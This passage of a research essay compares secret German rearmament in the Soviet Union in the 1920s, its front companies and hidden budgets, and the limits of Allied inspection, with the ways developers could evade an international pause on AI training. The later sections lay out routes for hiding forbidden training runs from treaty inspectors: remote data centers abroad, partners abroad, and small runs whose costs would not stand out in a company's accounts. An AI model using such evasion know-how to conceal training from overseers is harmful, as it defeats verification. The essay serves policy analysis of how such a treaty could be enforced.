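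Teaching took place in summer. Students learned to drive, command and maintain tanks, and practiced gunnery. No more than about a dozen German officers attended at once, and some stayed for up to two years. Johnson, citing Müller's memoir, writes that the students dressed the dummies on the shooting range in Polish uniforms.

Johnson counts more than 200 Soviet and German students in all, and Junge about 30 German tank specialists. These figures would mean Soviet students outnumbered Germans by more than five to one. Some research on the declassified documents, however, describes the Soviet officers at Kama mainly as observers or assistants, so Johnson's total may include men who watched and helped as well as those who took a full course. Even so, a Red Army officer quoted in War on the Rocks reported that the school had taught the Soviets much about tactics, driving and marksmanship.

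German companies sent teams of engineers who lived at the school and tested new tanks, sometimes alongside Soviet engineers. Johnson names Krupp, Rheinmetall and Daimler as the most notable companies, while his article in War on the Rocks names Krupp, Daimler and M.A.N. The article also lists Heinz Guderian, later Germany's best-known tank general, among those who visited, worked or taught at Kama, though he may have gone there only once, with an inspection party.

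The rules on discharge and false names applied to officers going to any of the bases. Conditions at Kama may have been stricter than at Lipetsk. Speidel recalls that the Germans at one other base lived more or less behind barbed wire, but he does not say whether it was Kama or Tomka.

### Gas trials at Podosinki and Tomka

The first joint gas trials took place in the autumn of 1926 at Podosinki, on the edge of Moscow. The German chemists traveled as employees of a company that supposedly dealt in agricultural products. They tried different ways of spraying chemicals from aircraft and, according to Johnson, also studied how to cover a city with gas from the air.

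Some of the test runs were inaccurate, which was a serious problem so close to the capital. The partners therefore planned a much larger, purpose-built site on the lower Volga and called it Tomka, though no place of that name existed. The site was probably at Volsk, a town in the Saratov region. War on the Rocks puts it near Samara, but Johnson's later paper places it in the Saratov region and Junge places it at Volsk itself.

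Yakov Fishman, the head of the Soviet chemical weapons program, led Tomka jointly with the German chemists Alexander von Grundherr and Ludwig von Sicherer. Soviet and German scientists tested new gases and ways of spreading them, especially bombing, and studied how to treat gas casualties. The trials persuaded Reichswehr leaders that gas would not fit the fast-moving warfare they were planning.

Junge dates the trials at Tomka from 1928 to 1931, but Johnson writes in War on the Rocks that the joint sites operated until 1933. Johnson's date deserves more weight because he worked from German and Russian archives. The work at Tomka may still have slowed before the site closed. The Red Army kept the grounds and turned them into its main center for chemical weapons.

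### What outsiders could have seen

Distance and Soviet cooperation kept most foreigners away from the sites. Someone who got close, or who watched the right port or railway line, could have noticed the following.

- People: about 200 Germans spent the summer at Lipetsk and moved freely in and around a small town, where hundreds of Soviet workers met them every day. At Kama, German officers and company engineers worked beside Soviet officers. Chemists employed by an agricultural firm turned up at an airfield outside Moscow. In Germany, officers disappeared from the army list and later returned to it.
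- Shipments: the 50 Fokkers filled at least 50 large crates at Stettin. Building materials followed by sea and rail, and test equipment traveled in both directions every year. Aircraft crossed the Baltic states at high altitude. The companies also had to get their prototype tanks to Kazan, and a tank is difficult to pass off as farm machinery.
- Buildings: Lipetsk grew from a neglected airfield into a modern base with five large hangars, a rail connection and housing for a few hundred people. Kama needed shooting ranges and ground for driving, and Tomka was new construction in open country. Speidel places the Lipetsk airfield on high ground just above the town and Junge 20 kilometers from it, which would have made a difference to what the townspeople saw. Speidel had worked there.
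- Noise: at Lipetsk, fighters flew in formation and dropped bombs through the summer, and the instructors kept flying in winter. Tanks drove and fired at Kama. At Podosinki, aircraft sprayed chemicals within reach of Moscow.
- Accidents: three crashes at Lipetsk killed people, and each left bodies to send home and a family to whom the army could not tell the truth. Boats carrying munitions sank in the Baltic. Some of the gas trials at Podosinki missed their targets.

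## Whether an AI pause would move training to other countries

The Reichswehr moved work abroad when it was banned at home, and a developer might do the same under an AI pause. The argument for this from the German case has five premises.

1. The limit binds some territories or parties and leaves others free.
2. The work can move.
3. Some state is capable of hosting it.
4. That state expects to gain more than it risks.
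5. Whoever moves the work keeps control of the result.

All five were broadly true of Germany. AI developers could move their work abroad much more easily than the Reichswehr could, because they can use a foreign data center without anyone traveling. But a country would find it harder to host them, because it would need chips that very few companies can make.

The best recent evidence comes from US export controls, which block the sale of Nvidia's most advanced AI chips to Chinese companies. Several of these companies have trained their models on the same chips in other countries. They had not promised to stop training, and renting chips abroad was legal until November 2026. Their behavior is therefore good evidence of how easily training moves when moving is legal, but weaker evidence of what a developer would attempt in secret.

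### Who would remain free to train

A pause by one company, or by agreement among several, gives people little reason to move abroad. It applies to a company wherever it trains, and staff or investors who wanted to continue could join a rival in the same city that hasn't paused.

Only a treaty between states gives developers a reason to change countries. The MIRI draft would require each member to prevent forbidden training runs by "any entity within its jurisdiction". A state that stayed out would have no such duty.

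One reply is that almost every state able to host a large training run would join the pause. The Treaty of Versailles left out a great power, whereas the MIRI draft starts with the United States and China. Scher and colleagues expect these two to bring in nearly all the others by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and by sanctioning those that still refuse. They estimate that a pause by the two countries alone, without enforcement elsewhere, would last only until the next closest developer caught up, probably in a couple of years.

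This reply works well if nearly every state has joined the treaty. It is much weaker in the first years, when some governments would still be negotiating their terms and inspectors would still be looking for existing chips.

### What a developer would have to move

Chips are the hardest part of AI training to move. They are physical goods with serial numbers, and people who smuggle them risk prosecution. A large new data center also needs a grid connection and specialized equipment, which can take years to arrange. A developer in a hurry would therefore look for chips already installed in a data center abroad.

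Model weights are the easiest part to move abroad. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, by the law firm Wiley, describes a January 2025 US rule meant to control exports of the weights of advanced models whose developers keep them private. The government never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026. Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the Chinese data center operator GDS Holdings, told Asia Times that US controls restrict shipments of chips but not the movement of data or trained models.

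Staff can stay in their home country and run a training job on rented machines abroad over a network. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes training runs as far less dependent on location than serving a finished model, because users notice a delay in the model's answers.

Chinese companies may not move private data out of the country, so a company that wants to adapt a model to a Chinese client's records has to do that training in China. This restricts a profitable part of the business, but a company can still pretrain a general model on public text abroad.

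The Reichswehr had to send pilots to the Soviet Union through Latvia under false names and ship 50 fighters from Stettin in crates. A developer using a foreign data center remotely would not have to move anything comparable across a border. Most of the evidence an inspector could find would be at the data center or in its contracts and accounts.

### Chinese developers that trained abroad

In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in data centers across Southeast Asia (*China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, The Irish Times, 2025). According to the report, training abroad had increased steadily since April, when the US government restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The companies typically leased data centers owned and operated by non-Chinese firms.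 A data center operator in Singapore called this "an obvious choice" and pointed out that it was legal.

DeepSeek was an exception. It had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the US bans took effect, and it was working with the Chinese chipmaker Huawei on replacements. A developer with enough chips at home has less reason to look for a host country. If a treaty leaves large domestic stocks of chips unmonitored, little training may move abroad, and the bigger problem may be training within member countries.

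The issue became more urgent in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that scored almost as well as the latest ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. A senior White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining banned chips illegally and of using others remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that remote use was legal at the time. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls, then began listing the countries where Chinese companies used Nvidia chips remotely. Its powers had developed around physical goods, and it was unclear whether they covered cloud contracts.

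By 12 November, Chinese companies were trying to rent more capacity abroad before the rules changed, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). Four days later, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), required a license to supply advanced chips to any data center in the world that would provide a significant amount of compute to a Chinese company. Data centers that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a license. The rule also required licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around its limits on chip shipments.

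Much of the reporting on individual companies relies on anonymous sources, and nobody has published a count of the models trained abroad. But the accounts are consistent, and the US government wrote a rule against the practice, so there is little doubt that training can move to other countries.

The November rule also shows how a government can make it harder to move training abroad. It makes the supply of chips conditional on how they are used, so a data center that serves a forbidden customer risks losing its future supply. Remote access is cheap and fast, but it depends on hardware from a company that a government can regulate.

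### A licensing threshold too high for a pause

The US rule was not designed for a pause, and its threshold is too high for one. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That is 15,840 TPP, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s.

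At 40 percent of their top speed, 760 H100s would perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second and reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 39 days. The draft requires monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which would need about five years to reach the limit at the same efficiency. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, calls the US threshold low and thinks it covers almost any AI data center. That is true for the commercial market, but a pause has to cover much smaller sites.

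### What a host would need

A country hosting AI training first needs chips, and their production depends on a handful of firms. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips use, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten do not expect anyone to be able to build a secret factory for the most advanced AI chips in the next few years.

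Southeast Asian hosts soon felt this dependence. On 1 December 2026, less than two weeks after the US rule took effect, Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* reported that Nvidia had told its partners in the region that it was temporarily halting shipments. The Soviet Union was never this dependent on the Allies for what it offered the Reichswehr, because it had its own land and airspace and the Germans brought the aircraft.

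Stopping chip shipments does not disable the chips a host country already has, though. A country that built large data centers before a pause could offer them to a foreign developer for years. This is the best reason to think capable hosts would exist, and it grows stronger as more countries build large data centers.

A host country also needs electricity, often gigawatts of it for the largest sites used by frontier developers. Some countries have plenty and can approve construction quickly. Many others would not have enough for the largest training runs, but few of these would be ruled out as hosts for a modest violation, because a run just above the MIRI limit would need far less power.

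### What a host would gain and risk

Governments already compete for data centers. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) describes billions of dollars in pledged investment from American and Chinese companies, which favor South-east Asia partly because its governments say they are neutral between Washington and Beijing. *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA* (Satariano and Wu, 2026) reports the same competition in Malaysia, where the new data centers also strain local resources. Some Gulf states also contribute money from their sovereign wealth funds.

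Most of these gains do not depend on forbidden training. Under the MIRI draft, data centers could keep running finished models, and a member state could keep earning money from them. The Reichswehr could offer the Soviet leaders technology and instruction that they wanted and could hardly get anywhere else. An AI developer could match that offer only by sharing the model itself. A government that expected the model to bring a large military or economic advantage might accept a great deal of risk to get it.

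A small host country faces considerable risks. BIS has warned that it will look for countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule. It may respond with import restrictions, tighter licensing or a place on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign companies and people. These threats come from one government enforcing its own export policy. If the United States and China both backed a pause, they could threaten a host with the loss of its two main sources of investment.

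Data centers are also easy to attack. On 1 March 2026, during a US military operation against Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water from the fire suppression systems caused further damage. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards had targeted the Bahrain site because it supported US military and intelligence work. Brookings concludes that no agreement with a host country can guarantee a data center's safety.

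Iran's strikes are evidence that data centers are vulnerable, but not of what treaty members would dare to do, because Iran was attacking an enemy's infrastructure rather than enforcing a limit on AI. A government deciding whether to host forbidden training would still have reason to consider that cheap drones could disable an expensive data center. The Soviet Union faced less risk in the 1920s, when no Allied government was likely to attack an airfield deep inside its territory.

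The fourth premise looks doubtful for countries that depend on American chips and trade. It is more plausible for a large, well-armed state outside the treaty that already has its own chips. The Soviet Union resembled such a state more than it resembled Malaysia or Bahrain.

### Who would control the model

A host country might gain more than rent. Its laws may let it compel a company to disclose data or change how a data center operates, and it could also seize the machines. Speidel believed the Soviets could have closed Lipetsk whenever they liked, and an AI developer would depend at least as much on its host's goodwill.

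A stolen model is also more useful than a stolen blueprint, because anyone with the full weights and enough chips can run it immediately, whereas the Soviets still had to build whatever they copied from the Germans. But the developer can copy the weights home just as easily. Industry experts told Asia Times that Chinese companies can train models in Southeast Asia and then deploy them in China. A developer that moves abroad would therefore probably get its model but might have to share it, which is much the same bargain the Germans accepted at Lipetsk.

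The developer's own government may object to that bargain. If it had joined a pause, it could try to stop its companies from taking their models to a host country by restricting exports of model weights, as the US government tried to do in January 2025. If the law covered only private weights, as the US rule did, a foreign developer could still start from an openly released model. And no export law would help if the government itself supported the move, as the German government did with Lipetsk after 1928.

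### How the MIRI draft treats outsiders

The MIRI draft tries to deny countries outside the treaty the means to host AI training. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related text from If Anyone Builds It, has similar articles but gives power to a 15-member executive council that includes the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The council in the MIRI draft starts with only the United States and China.

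Under the annotated draft, members would normally approve sales of AI chips to each other and refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to states outside the treaty. Advanced chips not meant for AI would need authorization before they went to an outside state. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that only the MIRI draft would also restrict cloud access for outsiders. Without that restriction, a developer in an outside state could rent chips from a member even if it was not allowed to buy them.

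Taiwan needs special treatment because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims it as its own territory. Scher and colleagues propose an arrangement like the one Taiwan has with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan has not joined that treaty, but it says it follows its principles and accepts international inspections.

The location of chips already abroad matters, so each member of the treaty would have 120 days to find every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and move it to a declared facility. Members would then update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips.

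Inspectors would have no right to enter a state outside the treaty. Members could only apply pressure from outside or, as a last resort, sabotage or seize the chips there. Export controls would stop the state from acquiring more chips but would leave its existing ones running. Scher and colleagues stress that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so even a small share of the world's total could be too many.

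Nobody has a complete list of those chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that there are 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to particular companies and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

A fixed stock of chips also becomes more useful over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued outside the treaty, 1,000 chips could do after two years what took 9,000 at the start. The treaty's research bans would slow progress among its members, but developers elsewhere could keep improving their methods. Pressure on outside states would therefore have to work within a few years.

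### Three hard cases

A company that has paused training could still begin a large training run through a foreign subsidiary. If the company had promised to pause on its own, the run would effectively end the pause, because the parent controls the subsidiary. An agreement among companies would also fail if it named only the parent companies. A treaty would cover a subsidiary in a member state but might not cover one in a non-member state.

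A carefully worded pause can prevent most evasion through foreign subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the US rule on remote GPU access covers any customer whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China, so renting through a subsidiary elsewhere does not avoid the license requirement. A pause could use the same test and count every training run by a subsidiary as the parent's own.

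In a harder case, the paused company shares its training methods with an independent partner abroad. The partner owns or rents the chips, runs the training and keeps the model. Identifying the partner's ultimate parent does not help, because the paused company does not own the partner. This arrangement defeats the purpose of a single company's pause, and of an agreement among companies even when every signatory keeps its promise. The signatories could promise not to license their methods, but they would struggle to verify compliance, since researchers change jobs and publish papers.

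A treaty can do more, because it applies the same training limit to partners in every member state. If the partner is outside the treaty, its training run is not limited, but members can still be barred from helping with it. The annotated draft forbids members to assist banned research by funding, hosting, supervising or teaching it. A similar rule would have covered the German engineers who equipped Soviet factories and the instructors at Kama. It would not cover methods the partner learned before the treaty began.

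Finally, a host country might sign the treaty but not inspect its own data centers. A treaty that leaves inspection to each member would fail in such a country. The MIRI draft addresses this for declared training runs above 10^22 FLOP by requiring American and Chinese inspectors at the site to approve each run in writing before it starts. Company pauses do not depend on the host's government, though outside evaluators may still need its permission to enter.

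An undeclared run would need no such approval, so other members would have to suspect it and demand an inspection. Under the annotated draft, a majority of the council could order one, and the host would have 24 hours to open the site. The MIRI draft requires the United States and China to agree on the council's decisions, so either could apparently block an inspection of a friendly host. If one did, the country demanding the inspection would have to rely on its own intelligence and pressure. The host, still a member in good standing, could keep buying AI chips that a state outside the treaty could not.

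## Front companies and hidden budgets

A front company is a firm whose stated business hides who is paying for an activity, what the activity is, or who will use the result. The German armed forces used fronts for all three purposes. A film company that depended on navy money made real films, so it hid only who was paying. Chemists went to Moscow as employees of a farm supplier, which hid what they were doing. A civilian flying school could offer ordinary flight training while hiding that the army had plans for some of its graduates.

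Bank records and share registers can reveal who is paying, and a technically trained visitor can often recognize what is being done. The eventual user is harder to identify, because who that is may depend on plans that nobody has yet carried out.

| Front | Stated business | What it hid | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEFU, later WIKO | Promoting commercial ventures | Payer | Became WIKO in 1925 |
| Junkers works at Fili | Building aircraft | Payer | Went to the Soviets after about 150 aircraft |
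| Bersol | Chemicals | Payer and activity | Made mostly fertilizer by 1925 |
| GELA | Farm products | Activity | Covered the chemists' travel in 1926 |
| Flying schools and Lufthansa | Civil aviation | User, and part of the schools' funding | Kept operating |
| IvS | Ship design | Payer and user | Designed a submarine for construction in Spain |
| Caspar | Commercial aircraft | Payer and user | Tested prototypes from 1926 |
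| Phoebus | Films | Payer | Near collapse by August 1927 |

### The army's holding company

The army paid German firms in the Soviet Union through the Gesellschaft zur Förderung gewerblicher Unternehmungen (Society for the Promotion of Commercial Enterprises), or GEFU. GEFU had offices in Berlin and Moscow and passed on money from Special Group Russia, so that nothing linked the payments directly to the Reichswehr, the German embassy or the government. Byers's (2002) dissertation on the aircraft maker Hugo Junkers, *Power and Initiative in Twentieth Century Germany*, dates GEFU's founding to the summer of 1922, though other accounts suggest 1923.

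According to the editor's introduction to Speidel, GEFU's second task was to obtain artillery ammunition that Germany could neither make nor get from the Allies. In 1925 the army turned GEFU into the Wirtschaftskontor (roughly, "business office"), or WIKO. The new name did little to keep the company secret. In December 1926, a Social Democratic deputy attacked the army's Soviet dealings in the Reichstag, the German parliament, and he had information about both companies.

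### Junkers at Fili

Hugo Junkers built some of the most advanced all-metal aircraft in the world, but by 1921 he could hardly sell any. The Allies had extended the ban on German aircraft production and seized eleven of his airliners at Hamburg, a loss he put at 19 million marks. His workers were making cutlery, ice skates and cookware. A factory in Russia offered him a way back into aircraft production. He already knew that public money came with conditions, and in his diary in 1920 he had called them irritating.

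In November 1921 senior Reichswehr officers visited Junkers at his works in Dessau. He told them that he lacked the capital to start the venture or keep it going. They replied that the army would assume the existing risks. They meant the political risks, according to Byers, but Junkers thought they meant the financial ones too. For secrecy, no company lawyer attended, and Junkers kept no written record. The firm's letters referred to Russia as "Rumania".

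The misunderstanding grew in February 1922, when the army's negotiator, Oskar von Niedermayer, signed a provisional agreement in Moscow alongside the Junkers representatives. They had estimated that the first stage would need 350 million marks more than the army had allocated. Niedermayer's signature suggested that the army accepted the higher figure, but a secret annex, which Junkers did not see, repeated the army's original figure of 150 million.

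The army's March contract with Junkers provided 140 million paper marks, with 40 million to cover losses and costs and 100 million as working capital. Inflation soon reduced the value of this money. The first payment, of 40 million marks, was worth about $118,000, but a payment of 35 million in July was worth only about $66,000.

Under the final concession of November 1922, Junkers could build aircraft in Russia for 30 years. In return, he had to create a factory able to produce 300 aircraft and 450 engines a year by March 1924. The Soviet government promised to buy only a fifth of the output. Junkers was partly to blame for this. In March 1922 he had told the army there was no need to make the Soviets buy half, because his aircraft were clearly superior.

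HistoryNet reports that Fili built only about 150 aircraft in two years, a quarter of the contracted capacity, before Junkers handed the plant to the Soviets. The Soviet government could not afford more aircraft. By January 1926 Junkers was in mediation proceedings against the German state. The secrecy of 1921 now hurt both sides because Junkers had little on paper to support his claim, and the army had a hostile former partner who knew what it had been paying for.

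### Fertilizer and farm products

Bersol, a joint German-Soviet company probably founded in 1923, ran the poison gas plant near Samara. The German contractor was the chemical manufacturer Hugo Stoltzenberg. A chemical works was a natural cover because it could also sell ordinary products.

By 1925 the plant was making mostly fertilizer, its cover product, and small amounts of phosgene, a choking gas, according to Vandenbroeck's online history, a weaker source than the archival studies. The Soviets had expected half a million shells a year. Their inspector reported that the plant seemed unsafe and was unfit for mass production, and the Reichswehr concluded that Stoltzenberg had been lying to it about conditions there.

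According to Johnson, the chemists who ran the gas trials near Moscow in 1926 traveled for the Gesellschaft für landwirtschaftliche Artikel (Society for Agricultural Products), or GELA. GELA had a simpler job than Bersol, since it could give the chemists a reason to be in Russia without making or selling anything. Farming was a common disguise. HistoryNet also mentions military goods sent to Russia in boxes marked as farm machinery.

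### Lufthansa and the flying schools

Civil aviation gave the army its most durable cover because most of it was genuine. Germany's civilian flying schools trained sport and airline pilots, and the army paid for its own students to take the same courses. Speidel writes that these students could earn licenses up to an advanced civilian level and return every year for refresher flying.

The army's aviation staff also placed about 120 former military pilots, some at Lufthansa, the national airline founded in 1926, and others in squadrons that flew advertising. Airlines need experienced pilots, so nothing in Lufthansa's payroll or accounts would have looked odd. Lufthansa later flew a passenger version of the Heinkel He 111 with a smoking compartment in the space intended for bombs.

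The number of people flying in Germany rose every year, which Speidel says made the flying schools' military purpose harder to hide. Even so, an inspector who suspected the schools would have had to show what the army intended to do with their graduates.

### Captain Lohmann's navy funds

The navy had more secret money than the army's aviators and supervised it less closely. In early 1923 it put Captain Walter Lohmann, the head of its transport division, in charge of its "black" funds. *The Lohmann Affair*, a CIA study, puts these at almost $30 million. At least $25 million came from selling warships and submarines that the Allies had ordered scrapped. Another $2.5 million was the navy's share of money voted during the French occupation of the Ruhr. At 4.2 marks to the dollar, the total was about 125 million marks, more than the army's hidden aviation budget for a decade.

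Lohmann's technical projects were mostly sound. He subsidized the Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw (IvS), a submarine design office that three German shipyards ran in the Netherlands. The Versailles Treaty did not prevent a Dutch firm from designing submarines, so IvS mainly had to hide its connection to the German navy. It communicated with naval headquarters through a dummy firm called Mentor Bilanz. In 1926 Lohmann and Wilhelm Canaris, later the head of German military intelligence, arranged for a shipyard in Cadiz, Spain, to build a submarine designed by IvS. The project trained German technicians and tested torpedo tubes that did not release a telltale air bubble.

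That year Lohmann also bought the Caspar aircraft company outright, which tested "commercial" aircraft that closely resembled foreign fighters, bombers and reconnaissance planes. Severa, a flying service he financed, held exercises with the fleet and taught about a dozen young naval officers to fly each year.

Lohmann then tried to replenish the funds by going into business. He financed one company that planned to raise sunken ships by encasing them in ice and another that tried to make motor fuel from potatoes. In the spring of 1926 he founded the Berliner Bacon Company to take the British bacon market from the Danes, and he thought its refrigerated ships could carry troops in wartime. The company was bankrupt by mid-1927.

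Lohmann's most expensive venture was Phoebus, then Germany's third-largest film company. Between 1924 and 1927 he gave it more than $2.5 million, although its capital was only about $1 million. The money would have kept Lipetsk running for five years. He wanted patriotic films and hoped to use the company's foreign offices for spying. He told his superiors about only one of the five grants, a loan that needed their guarantee. To get their signatures, he said Lignose, a maker of raw film, would bear any loss. But he had secretly promised Lignose in writing that it would not have to pay.

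A single auditor, chosen by Lohmann, checked the funds, and he had no power to question whether a project made sense. The CIA study found no sign that Lohmann took money for himself, although Phoebus paid 1,000 marks a month to a woman he was supporting, who did no work in return.

### The blue budget

The army's regular source of secret money was a hidden part of the defense budget, which officials called the "blue" budget. Speidel describes how it worked.

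1. The defense ministry drew up its full budget and separated the secret projects into the blue part.
2. It showed the blue part to cabinet members and to a few chosen members of the Reichstag's budget committee.
3. For the full Reichstag, it replaced the blue part with invented requests, each with a plausible justification.
4. After the vote, it took that money out again and spent it on the secret projects.

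As an invented example, the ministry might need 6 million marks for spare parts and ask for 8 million. The Reichstag would approve the request because the sum and purpose were believable, and the ministry would spend the extra 2 million on something else. A deputy could have found the surplus only by knowing what the parts cost.

Aviation received about 100 million marks from the blue budget in the decade before 1933, an average of 10 million a year. Around 5 million a year went to training and other work in Germany, 3 million to developing and testing equipment, and 2 million to Lipetsk. Separate funds paid for the initial construction of Lipetsk and the purchase of its Fokker fighters.

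Those who knew included an official at the national audit office and one budget specialist each from the Center Party and the Social Democrats. The deception therefore depended on the silence of a few people whose job was to control public spending.

Payments to the three bases in the Soviet Union left little for an outsider to find, because both governments wanted them kept secret and neither had to explain them to a private bank. Berlin pooled the money and transferred it to Zentrale Moskau, the army's Moscow office, which drew rubles from the Soviet government at an agreed rate of 2.16 marks to the ruble. When Soviet wages and prices rose, the office had to cut projects or bargain for concessions, such as the Red Army's reduced rail fares.

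After the Lohmann scandal, the cabinet set up a secret commission to approve every hidden project. Its members were the heads of the army and navy, the finance minister and the president of the audit office. The navy gave its hidden "B" budget to an ordinary budget officer who could not start projects of his own. These controls strengthened the secret program. The CIA study reports that illegal spending then rose from $1.7 million in 1928 to $5.25 million in 1933 with no further abuse like Lohmann's.

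### Why the fronts failed

The fronts that had to sell something did worst. Junkers needed customers for aircraft and Lohmann for bacon, whereas IvS and Severa provided services the navy wanted anyway. A front that loses money also creates people with a grievance. According to War on the Rocks, Junkers passed details of the army's Russian program to members of the Reichstag after his losses at Fili.

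Lohmann's bank carried a similar risk, because anyone who obtained its records could have found nearly all of his projects. He had bought a controlling interest in the Berliner Bankverein in March 1925, and it then handled most of his payments, which made the projects easier to manage. The private bankers who still held shares were angry about the falling share price, which reflected failures such as the bacon company. The journalist who exposed Phoebus in August 1927 mentioned the bank but did not pursue the connection.

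Each front also added people who knew part of the story. At Phoebus, these included directors, lenders and an official at Lignose whom Lohmann had paid a $2,500 "negotiating fee". The journalist's source was a former director who had resigned in disgust. Such people could reveal who was paying without knowing why, and the journalist thought the navy was trying to help the political right.

Secrecy made it harder for the armed forces to control their own fronts. Niedermayer could promise money that the army had not agreed to spend, and Stoltzenberg could mislead it about a distant plant. These failures cost money and exposed particular ventures, but secret rearmament continued to grow after both scandals, and the blue budget and the flying schools continued.

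### Seeing a data center without knowing its user

A large data center is easier to find than a secret budget. Epoch AI maps such sites from satellite images and public permits. In November 2025 its survey covered about 15 percent of the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a site might not reveal who uses its compute or how much they use. AI companies rent compute from firms such as Oracle and Amazon, and sometimes keep secret the arrangement for a particular site.

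Many sites also have several tenants. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, estimate that shared facilities make up more than 90 percent of public data centers and about a fifth of global computing capacity. The landlords rarely advertise who their tenants are. In 2024 the US government proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of customers who train AI models, but Shah and Feldman describe the proposal as effectively dead. The US rule of November 2026 gives chip suppliers and data centers a reason to identify Chinese customers, but does not require them to identify every customer.

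The German cases suggest that inspectors would need both ownership and payment records. A share register would have linked Lohmann to his bank and perhaps to Caspar. It would have shown nothing wrong at Fili, because Hugo Junkers owned his company and only the contract and the payments connected it to the army. A data center could likewise have an independent owner and still do all its work for a developer that had promised to pause. Inspectors could also look for companies that spend far more than their visible business could support, since that mismatch exposed Phoebus.

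Payment records would be less useful for detecting a small violation. A training run at the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP would take about 700,000 hours of H100 time at 40 percent efficiency. At an assumed rental price of two dollars an hour, that would cost $1.4 million, which would hardly stand out in a large technology company's accounts. Usage records may be more revealing than the price, since a commercial provider has to measure each customer's usage to bill them. A developer that owns its data center has no such bills for an inspector to check.

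Commercial failure is also less likely to cause leaks than it was in the 1920s. Fili lost money because too few customers bought its aircraft, but a data center can earn a normal income from lawful customers while one tenant breaks a pause. Disputes over money would still produce informants, and a treaty could protect them, but inspectors could not rely on someone like Hugo Junkers coming forward.

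The blue budget is the most troubling precedent if a data center's customer is a government. Modern governments already have classified budgets that most legislators cannot examine in detail, so they might not need to invent budget requests. Financial records could then look regular, and inspectors would need the data center's own records of which jobs it ran and for whom.

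## What the Allied inspectors could not inspect

The Allied inspectors in Germany could have asked for many of the records that the army's front companies and hidden budgets left behind. The Treaty of Versailles required the German government to give them any document they thought necessary. It also let them go to "any point whatever in German territory" as often as they wished. Germany had to pay for the inspections, according to the US State Department's annotated text, *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)*.

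Three commissions divided the work. The naval commission supervised the breaking up of warships until September 1924, and the air commission listed aircraft and visited airfields until March 1922. The Control Commission, which lasted longest, dealt with the army. Separate branches checked the number of soldiers, collected and destroyed weapons, and dismantled fortifications. The inspections cost Germany about 28.8 million gold marks, less than a quarter of the amount in Captain Lohmann's secret naval funds.

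According to its French president, General Nollet, the Control Commission had 337 officers and about 700 enlisted men. General Morgan, a British member of the commission, thought this was too few, and Burns and Urquidi agree in *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a study for the US arms control agency. The inspectors also had no power to compel anyone. If a German officer turned them away, they could only report it to the Allied ambassadors in Paris and ask for diplomatic pressure or sanctions.

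### How the liaison officers obstructed visits

Article 206 required Germany to attach a "qualified representative" to each commission, who would receive its messages and supply documents. The German army used this duty to set up a liaison office, the Army Peace Commission, under General August von Cramon. This arrangement surprised the Germans, who had assumed that Allied inspectors would travel wherever they liked without warning.

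The Treaty of Versailles gave the Allied inspectors the right to visit any site in Germany. In practice, a German liaison officer accompanied them, and if he was absent, the officer in charge of a site could use that as an excuse to refuse them entry. The German side therefore usually had to know about a visit in advance. The inspectors spent much of their time at sites where the staff had been warned. They also spent time on false leads, such as a rumor that workers could reassemble baby carriages as machine guns.

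Burns and Urquidi describe several other ways liaison officers delayed inspections. The officers said they needed permission from a higher authority to answer a question. They put off visits to barracks and factories, saying that someone might attack the inspectors. Sometimes the liaison officer disappeared partway through the day.

The naval inspectors had the same trouble. In the spring of 1920 they complained that liaison officers were helping to conceal war material. They saw some improvement in June, but by January 1921 the destruction of weapons had almost stopped again. Violence was much rarer than obstruction. Crowds stoned Allied vehicles at Ingolstadt and Passau in the autumn of 1922, but General Bingham, the British officer who ran the weapons branch, called these incidents exceptional and gave the Germans some credit for how smoothly the rest of the work had gone.

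### What the inspectors found and destroyed

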